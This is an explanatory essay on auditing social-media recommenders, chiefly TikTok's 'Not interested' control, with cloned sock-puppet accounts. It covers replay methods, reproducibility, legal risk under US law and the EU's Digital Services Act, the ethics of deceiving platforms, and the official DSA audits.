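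Experiments with clones need far smaller samples when the effect on the feed is large, because the accounts start from the same history. Researchers can also choose that history, whereas they can't change what people did before an experiment. The participants in Gauthier and colleagues' study who started on the chronological feed had moved away from X's default, so both the kind of people they were and what they had seen may have made them respond differently. With clones, researchers could assign the history at random, giving some accounts the follows that the algorithm encourages before switching all the accounts to the chronological feed. That would show how much those follows keep the feed conservative, but not whether they change anyone's opinions.

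Real accounts can sometimes provide an exact match too. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin et al., 2025) used data from 806 Twitter users whose algorithmic and chronological feeds other researchers had collected at the same time. Each user's history is the same for both feeds, so no cloning is needed. But this works only where a platform offers two feeds for one account, and it cannot show what would have happened if the user had behaved differently.

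Researchers can also use clones to test material they would hesitate to show people. Liu and colleagues point out that their automated accounts could play alt-right videos without exposing participants to them. Piccardi and colleagues showed additional hostile posts to consenting volunteers, who reported more anger and sadness while using the feed. Deliberately filling someone's feed with betting clips when they have a gambling problem would be much harder to justify.

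Auditors can create clones or use browser extensions without a platform's cooperation, but extensions have so far worked mainly on desktop computers. This is a serious limitation on TikTok, where mobile devices account for around two-thirds of traffic, according to figures cited by Kaplan and colleagues, who used emulated phones to test the app itself.

### Cloning donated histories

Researchers could combine the two approaches by cloning the histories of real people. Hosseinmardi and colleagues did part of this by having bots replay YouTube users' viewing histories, but they could not ask those users what they thought of the resulting recommendations.

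Suppose 50 people donate their viewing histories and each names a topic they want to see less of. The researchers create two clone accounts from each history. One clone uses a feed control to reject the topic, while the other behaves the same way but doesn't use the control. The average difference within the 50 pairs in the share of the feed on that topic is an estimate of the control's effect across these histories.

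The researchers could then show each donor unlabeled samples of videos from both feeds and ask which feed they prefer. If the control made no difference to donors' preferences, there would be only about a 3 percent chance that at least 33 of the 50 would choose the same kind of feed. This would measure donors' immediate preferences, not how they feel after weeks of using the feed, but it would spare them weeks of content they find harmful.

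Donated records could also help settle the disagreement between Mozilla's trial and the sock-puppet experiment. Researchers could take a volunteer who rejected five videos over several months and have two clones watch everything that person watched, with only one clone making the five rejections. If the clones' recommendations barely differed, a few rejections would have little effect on an account with that history. A large difference would make it more likely that the effects in Mozilla's trial were weak because volunteers used YouTube's own buttons.

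Cloning accounts with long histories would be slow on YouTube. At the pace of Hosseinmardi and colleagues' bots, a history of 1,000 videos would take almost three days per clone. Replay would avoid the viewing time on TikTok, but researchers would have to construct the app's messages from the donated records, and the copies might still lack likes, follows and searches. Since the results are meant to apply to the donors, the researchers should first check that each donor's current feed resembles the feeds of fresh clones.

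## Can a cloning audit be repeated, and is it allowed?

An audit describes a platform during a few weeks, so someone has to repeat it before anyone can rely on its findings years later. Mosnar and colleagues repeated the TikTok audits by Boeker and Urman and by Vombatkere and colleagues, which took about nine person-months over five months. They found that watching videos had replaced following creators as the strongest influence on the feed.

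Much of the effort went into reconstructing what the earlier teams had done. One team's published code lacked a description of its database, and the link to the other's code no longer worked. The papers left out details such as how long an account should watch certain videos, and their text sometimes didn't match the code. TikTok had also changed. About one item in 20 was now a livestream, and one in four was an advertisement. The bots relied on the website's structure to find buttons, but that structure changed several times during the new audit and differed between countries. In Italy, TikTok banned accounts so quickly that the audit could not run.

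The new ranking is also less certain than it sounds. When accounts watched some videos for longer, their feeds became only one or two percentage points less similar to those of the control accounts, and the researchers give no confidence intervals. They warn that the choice of measure can change the findings. Most feeds from different countries were about a tenth as similar as feeds from the same country when measured by strict hashtag overlap. Under a looser measure that needs only one matching hashtag, they were about 65 percent similar, compared with 80 to 90 percent for feeds from the same country.

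### Did the platform register the action?

Mosnar and colleagues requested their accounts' data from TikTok under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The watch histories matched what the bots had done almost exactly, but most of the likes and follows were missing. Most were also missing for ordinary accounts whose owners used only the website, so bot detection can't be the whole explanation. Actions taken in the mobile app appeared as expected. If the recommender also ignored the missing actions, the audit compared watching with actions that had no effect on recommendations.

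A platform may use data that it leaves out of the copy it sends, so a missing entry doesn't prove that the recommender ignored an action. In the same audit, accounts that liked videos on chosen subjects eventually received more videos on those subjects than accounts that watched them for longer. This is only weak evidence that the likes counted, because the rise came after about 1,000 videos, the total each account was supposed to see.

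Anyone testing a feed control should therefore confirm that the platform registered it before concluding that it is weak. Kaplan and colleagues used the mobile app, which makes missing records less likely, and the large effect in their small cooking test shows that TikTok registered at least many of the presses. They describe no check of the presses on each account, however, and a single faulty account could have changed that result. An account whose presses failed would have looked to TikTok like one that simply kept watching, and those accounts had a cooking share of 30.5 percent. If one of the two pressing accounts had failed in this way, the average for that arm would have been about

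(4.75 + 30.5) / 2 = 17.6 percent,

which is slightly worse than the 16 percent for skipping. Nothing suggests that this happened in the main runs, but pressing showed no significant advantage in five of the fifteen, and a check could rule out failed presses as the reason.

The researchers recorded the traffic between the app and TikTok so they could look for a message reporting each press and for the server's reply. Screenshots can also show what was on the screen when an account acted. *D4.1 Audit execution and evaluation methods* (2026), from KInIT, the Slovak institute where Mosnar works, describes software that takes a screenshot every second.

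Auditors should decide in advance which failures exclude an account. If they investigate only the accounts whose feeds look wrong, they will tend to exclude accounts where the control really didn't work.

### Why replay breaks easily

Replay depends on parts of the app that TikTok doesn't document. These include three server addresses, the message format, a compression dictionary that the app loads from an encrypted file, and the code that signs each message. TikTok can change any of them in a routine update without meaning to stop researchers.

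If the signature changed, the server would reject the messages and the researchers would notice. It would be worse if the server still accepted the messages but the recommender silently stopped using them. All the clones would then start without any interest in the topic, the feeds in both arms would contain little of it, and the auditor might conclude that pressing and skipping work equally well.

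Kaplan and colleagues tested replay before the main experiment, but the runs then took almost four weeks. Recommendations on the topic declined during every run, so the clones must have been getting some at the start. A short test before each run would give more direct evidence that replay had worked. Among 50 recommendations, a working clone with a cooking share of 30 percent would have about 15 cooking videos, while a clone that had lost its history would have about four. An auditor who required at least nine would reject a working clone about 2 percent of the time and accept a failed one about as often, assuming that the videos are independent.

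Re-enactment, in which accounts watch the videos, can also fail when a platform moves its buttons. KInIT keeps each account's instructions in a fixed file, separate from the code that clicks the buttons, so that when the website changes, developers can repair the code without altering the instructions.

### What another team would need

Kaplan and colleagues published enough for another team to run a similar experiment, but not to repeat theirs exactly.

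| Material | Released? | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental design and run dates | Yes | Running the same phases and arms |
| Classifier prompt and keywords | Yes | Classifying videos in the same way, while OpenAI still offers the model |
| Tool for recovering message formats from an app's code | Yes, as open source | Doing part of the work that replay requires |
| Code that rewrites, signs and sends the records | No | Cloning accounts without rebuilding the method |
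| Lists of the videos in the original accounts' histories | No | Giving new clones the same histories |
| Classifications of individual videos | No | Checking the counts and trying other analyses |

The lists of videos would be especially useful, although some of the videos may have disappeared since.

The cloning code calls for more care because anyone who had it could send TikTok reports of views that never took place, for example to make a video look popular. Kaplan and colleagues write that they do not anticipate misuse of their work, but this risk seems real. They could share the code on request with researchers who explain what they need it for. *The DSA's Blind Spot* similarly shares its data only for research, though its analysis code is public.

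A team repeating the experiment would also have to choose between the 2025 histories and new ones. Reusing the old ones would keep the input the same, but a history full of old videos might no longer produce a strong interest. Newly recorded histories would be more realistic, but a different result could come from the new histories rather than from a change in TikTok. Running both at once would let the team tell these explanations apart. Whichever histories it uses, the team should compare the gap between pressing and skipping across years, not the shares themselves.

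### Is it legal in the United States?

*When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler, 2025) says that platforms' terms of service routinely prohibit activities needed to study the platforms. A researcher who breaks the terms may be in breach of contract, but the damages are typically close to zero if the research did no serious harm to the site. The platform can also suspend the researcher's accounts, and researchers have little right to get them back. Meta suspended the accounts of Laura Edelson and others at New York University who had studied its handling of political advertising.

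For years, it was unclear whether breaking the terms could also be a crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits using a computer "without authorization" or in a way that exceeds authorized access. Researchers who wanted to use false profiles to test job websites for discrimination challenged the law in court. They included Christian Sandvig, the lead author of *Auditing Algorithms*, and Alan Mislove, who later co-wrote the TikTok study. In 2018, a federal trial court in Washington found that they had a free-speech interest in "harmlessly misrepresenting their identities to target websites". In 2020, in *Sandvig v. Barr*, the court dismissed the case because it concluded that the act did not cover the planned research. Other courts don't have to follow that interpretation.

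The Supreme Court narrowed the act further in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that people who are allowed to use a computer do not break the law merely by using it for a purpose the owner dislikes. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring charges over good-faith security research, but a study of recommendations may not qualify.

These decisions help ordinary sock puppets more than they help replay. A sock puppet logs in with its own valid account and uses the app as any user would. To make replay work, Kaplan and colleagues disabled the app's protection against interception and extracted an encryption key. That may raise a separate issue under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The act has exemptions for some reverse engineering and security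 research, but it is uncertain whether they cover an audit like this one. Publishing cloning code could be riskier than using it because, as Xiao and colleagues note, the temporary exemptions protect people who bypass a measure themselves but not those who distribute tools for doing so.

Xiao and colleagues consider fraud law the neglected legal risk. To prove wire fraud, a prosecutor has to show a material deception, an intent to defraud, the use of interstate communications, and a scheme that would have deprived the victim of money or property. A clone clearly involves deception, since it gives TikTok a false viewing history. It is much less clear that TikTok loses any property, because its recommendations are free to anyone with an account. But the Supreme Court has held that confidential business information can be property, and the workings of TikTok's private message system are closer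 to that than its recommendations are.

Courts have sometimes protected undercover reporters in a similar position. In *Desnick v. ABC*, an appeals court rejected a fraud claim partly because the reporters' only scheme was to expose bad practices. But prosecutors charged the activist Aaron Swartz with wire fraud partly for disguising his computer's network identity while he downloaded academic articles. Xiao and colleagues advise researchers to use no more deception than the study needs, to avoid obtaining anything of value, and to consult a lawyer, because an ethics board's approval does not settle the legal questions.

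### What does European law allow?

Mosnar and colleagues interpret Article 40(12) of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) as letting researchers break a platform's terms when they study systemic risks, such as the spread of harmful content. The provision requires very large platforms to give qualifying researchers access to publicly accessible data on their services. It does not mention false accounts, and a personalised feed that only one account can see may not count as publicly accessible.

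Approved researchers can also use Article 40(4) to request non-public data through a national regulator. This data might show them how TikTok's system processes a press of "Not interested", which clones can't show directly. They would still depend on TikTok to supply accurate records, but a cloning audit could help check those records.

### Who bears the costs?

Whether a study is legal doesn't determine whether it is ethical. Xiao and colleagues propose three conditions for deception in computer science research. Researchers should use the least deceptive method that works, the study should be valuable enough to justify the deception, and bystanders should suffer little or no harm. They also consider deceiving a machine less troubling than deceiving a person, provided it doesn't indirectly deceive people.

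Cloning does well on the first two conditions. Researchers can't isolate what a button does by observing ordinary users, and many people depend on these controls. Kaplan and colleagues' clones never liked, commented or followed, and the team collected only public information. Mosnar and colleagues did use likes and follows, so they undid whatever they could afterwards.

The load on TikTok's servers was small. In each of the fifteen main runs, six accounts went through 400 videos each, for a total of 36,000 across all runs. A person who sees 200 videos a day would reach that number in six months.

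The effects on creators are harder to judge. Each of the 20 cooking clones in the main runs reported full views of the same 89 cooking videos, although nobody had watched them again. If TikTok counted these reports, 20 extra views would be negligible for a video with a million views but noticeable for one with a hundred, and might lead the recommender to show that video to more people. Pressing "Not interested" could lead it to show a video to fewer people. Auditors could reduce both effects by leaving videos with few views out of the histories they copy and by limiting how often they reuse each history. Advertisers may also pay for advertisements that no human sees.

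### Does a weak button break the Digital Services Act?

Sapiezynski told Northeastern Global News that a mislabeled button violates the DSA. Three articles of the act support that view to different degrees.

Article 25 of the DSA comes closest, since it prohibits platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise seriously impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. A button that did nothing would be a strong case for a violation. TikTok's "Not interested" button does reduce unwanted topics, so a case against it would depend on what TikTok's inconsistent descriptions led users to expect. Article 25 excludes practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers, so if TikTok's description of the button misleads consumers, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive might apply instead.

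The button's hidden position might be a separate problem under the same article. Researchers would need to test that with people, because the software that runs a clone is programmed with the button's location.

**Article 27** requires platforms to explain in their terms which main factors determine recommendations and how users can change those factors. If there are several options, users must be able to switch between them at any time, directly from the part of the interface that shows the recommendations. TikTok could argue that a press on one video is a signal to the recommender rather than such an option. Even if the article applies, it sets no minimum effect, so an audit with clones could not show that a drop from 30 to 16 percent is too small. It could show that TikTok's explanation is wrong, for example if TikTok promised fewer similar videos and the number did not fall.

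**Article 38** requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling. "Not interested" works by adding to the user's profile, so it is not such an option, and the relapses in the TikTok study are not evidence of a breach. Cloning would still be a good way to test compliance with this article. An auditor could switch clones of a betting account and some baseline accounts to the unprofiled feed. If the clones still received clearly more betting videos than the baseline accounts, TikTok would probably still be using their history. To support the conclusion that it was not, the auditor would need an equivalence test with enough accounts.

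Any such case would need accounts in the EU. Kaplan and colleagues work in Boston and do not report using European accounts.

### What the official auditors checked

The DSA already requires very large platforms to undergo and pay for an independent audit every year. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. The auditors checked whether users could choose between recommender options, but none measured how much those choices changed the feed.

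The firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. On YouTube, its auditors compared recommendations before and after changing the options and concluded that the options affected them, but did not say by how much. This comparison has the same weakness as Ines's two counts of her own feed. On Facebook and Instagram, the auditors confirmed that the control existed and was easy to reach. KPMG, which audited TikTok, wrote that it could not obtain enough evidence that the options had worked properly throughout the period.

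TikTok received a negative conclusion on this point, while the other platforms received positive ones on no stronger evidence. Solarova and colleagues point out that this penalises the auditor's candour about the limits of its evidence. They also found no assessment of whether the unprofiled options stop profiling, or whether users understand the controls and notice their effects.

The review covers only the public versions of the first reports, and later audits may be better. It recommends sock-puppet audits, a method that its authors' institute, KInIT, develops, as a supplement. It acknowledges that such audits are technically demanding, often simulate users crudely, are hard to repeat and can't replace checks of a platform's internal policies and security.

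The same institute has shown that sock puppets can test a specific legal rule. The DSA bans profiling-based advertising to minors, and *The DSA's Blind Spot* describes an audit of this ban on TikTok in December 2025. Over ten days, the researchers analysed three pairs of accounts, each made up of one minor and one adult with the same interest. As the law requires, formal advertisements shown to the minors did not follow their interests. Promotional videos that fall outside the legal definition of advertising did, especially when their creators had not labelled them as advertising. The audit used only one account per age and interest, so it can't show how much similar accounts would differ, but the researchers at least knew from the law what to look for.

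A regulator would first have to define what it means for a feed control to work, for example that it reduces a rejected topic by a minimum amount for 30 days. It could then ask the platform's official auditor to test the control on matched accounts. The auditor would not need replay, because the platform could copy an account's records on its own servers and run every copy through the same version of the recommender. Article 72 of the DSA already lets the European Commission order very large platforms to give it access to their databases and algorithms. Outside researchers could then repeat part of the test with their own clones, to check that ordinary accounts get the same results as the accounts the platform prepared.
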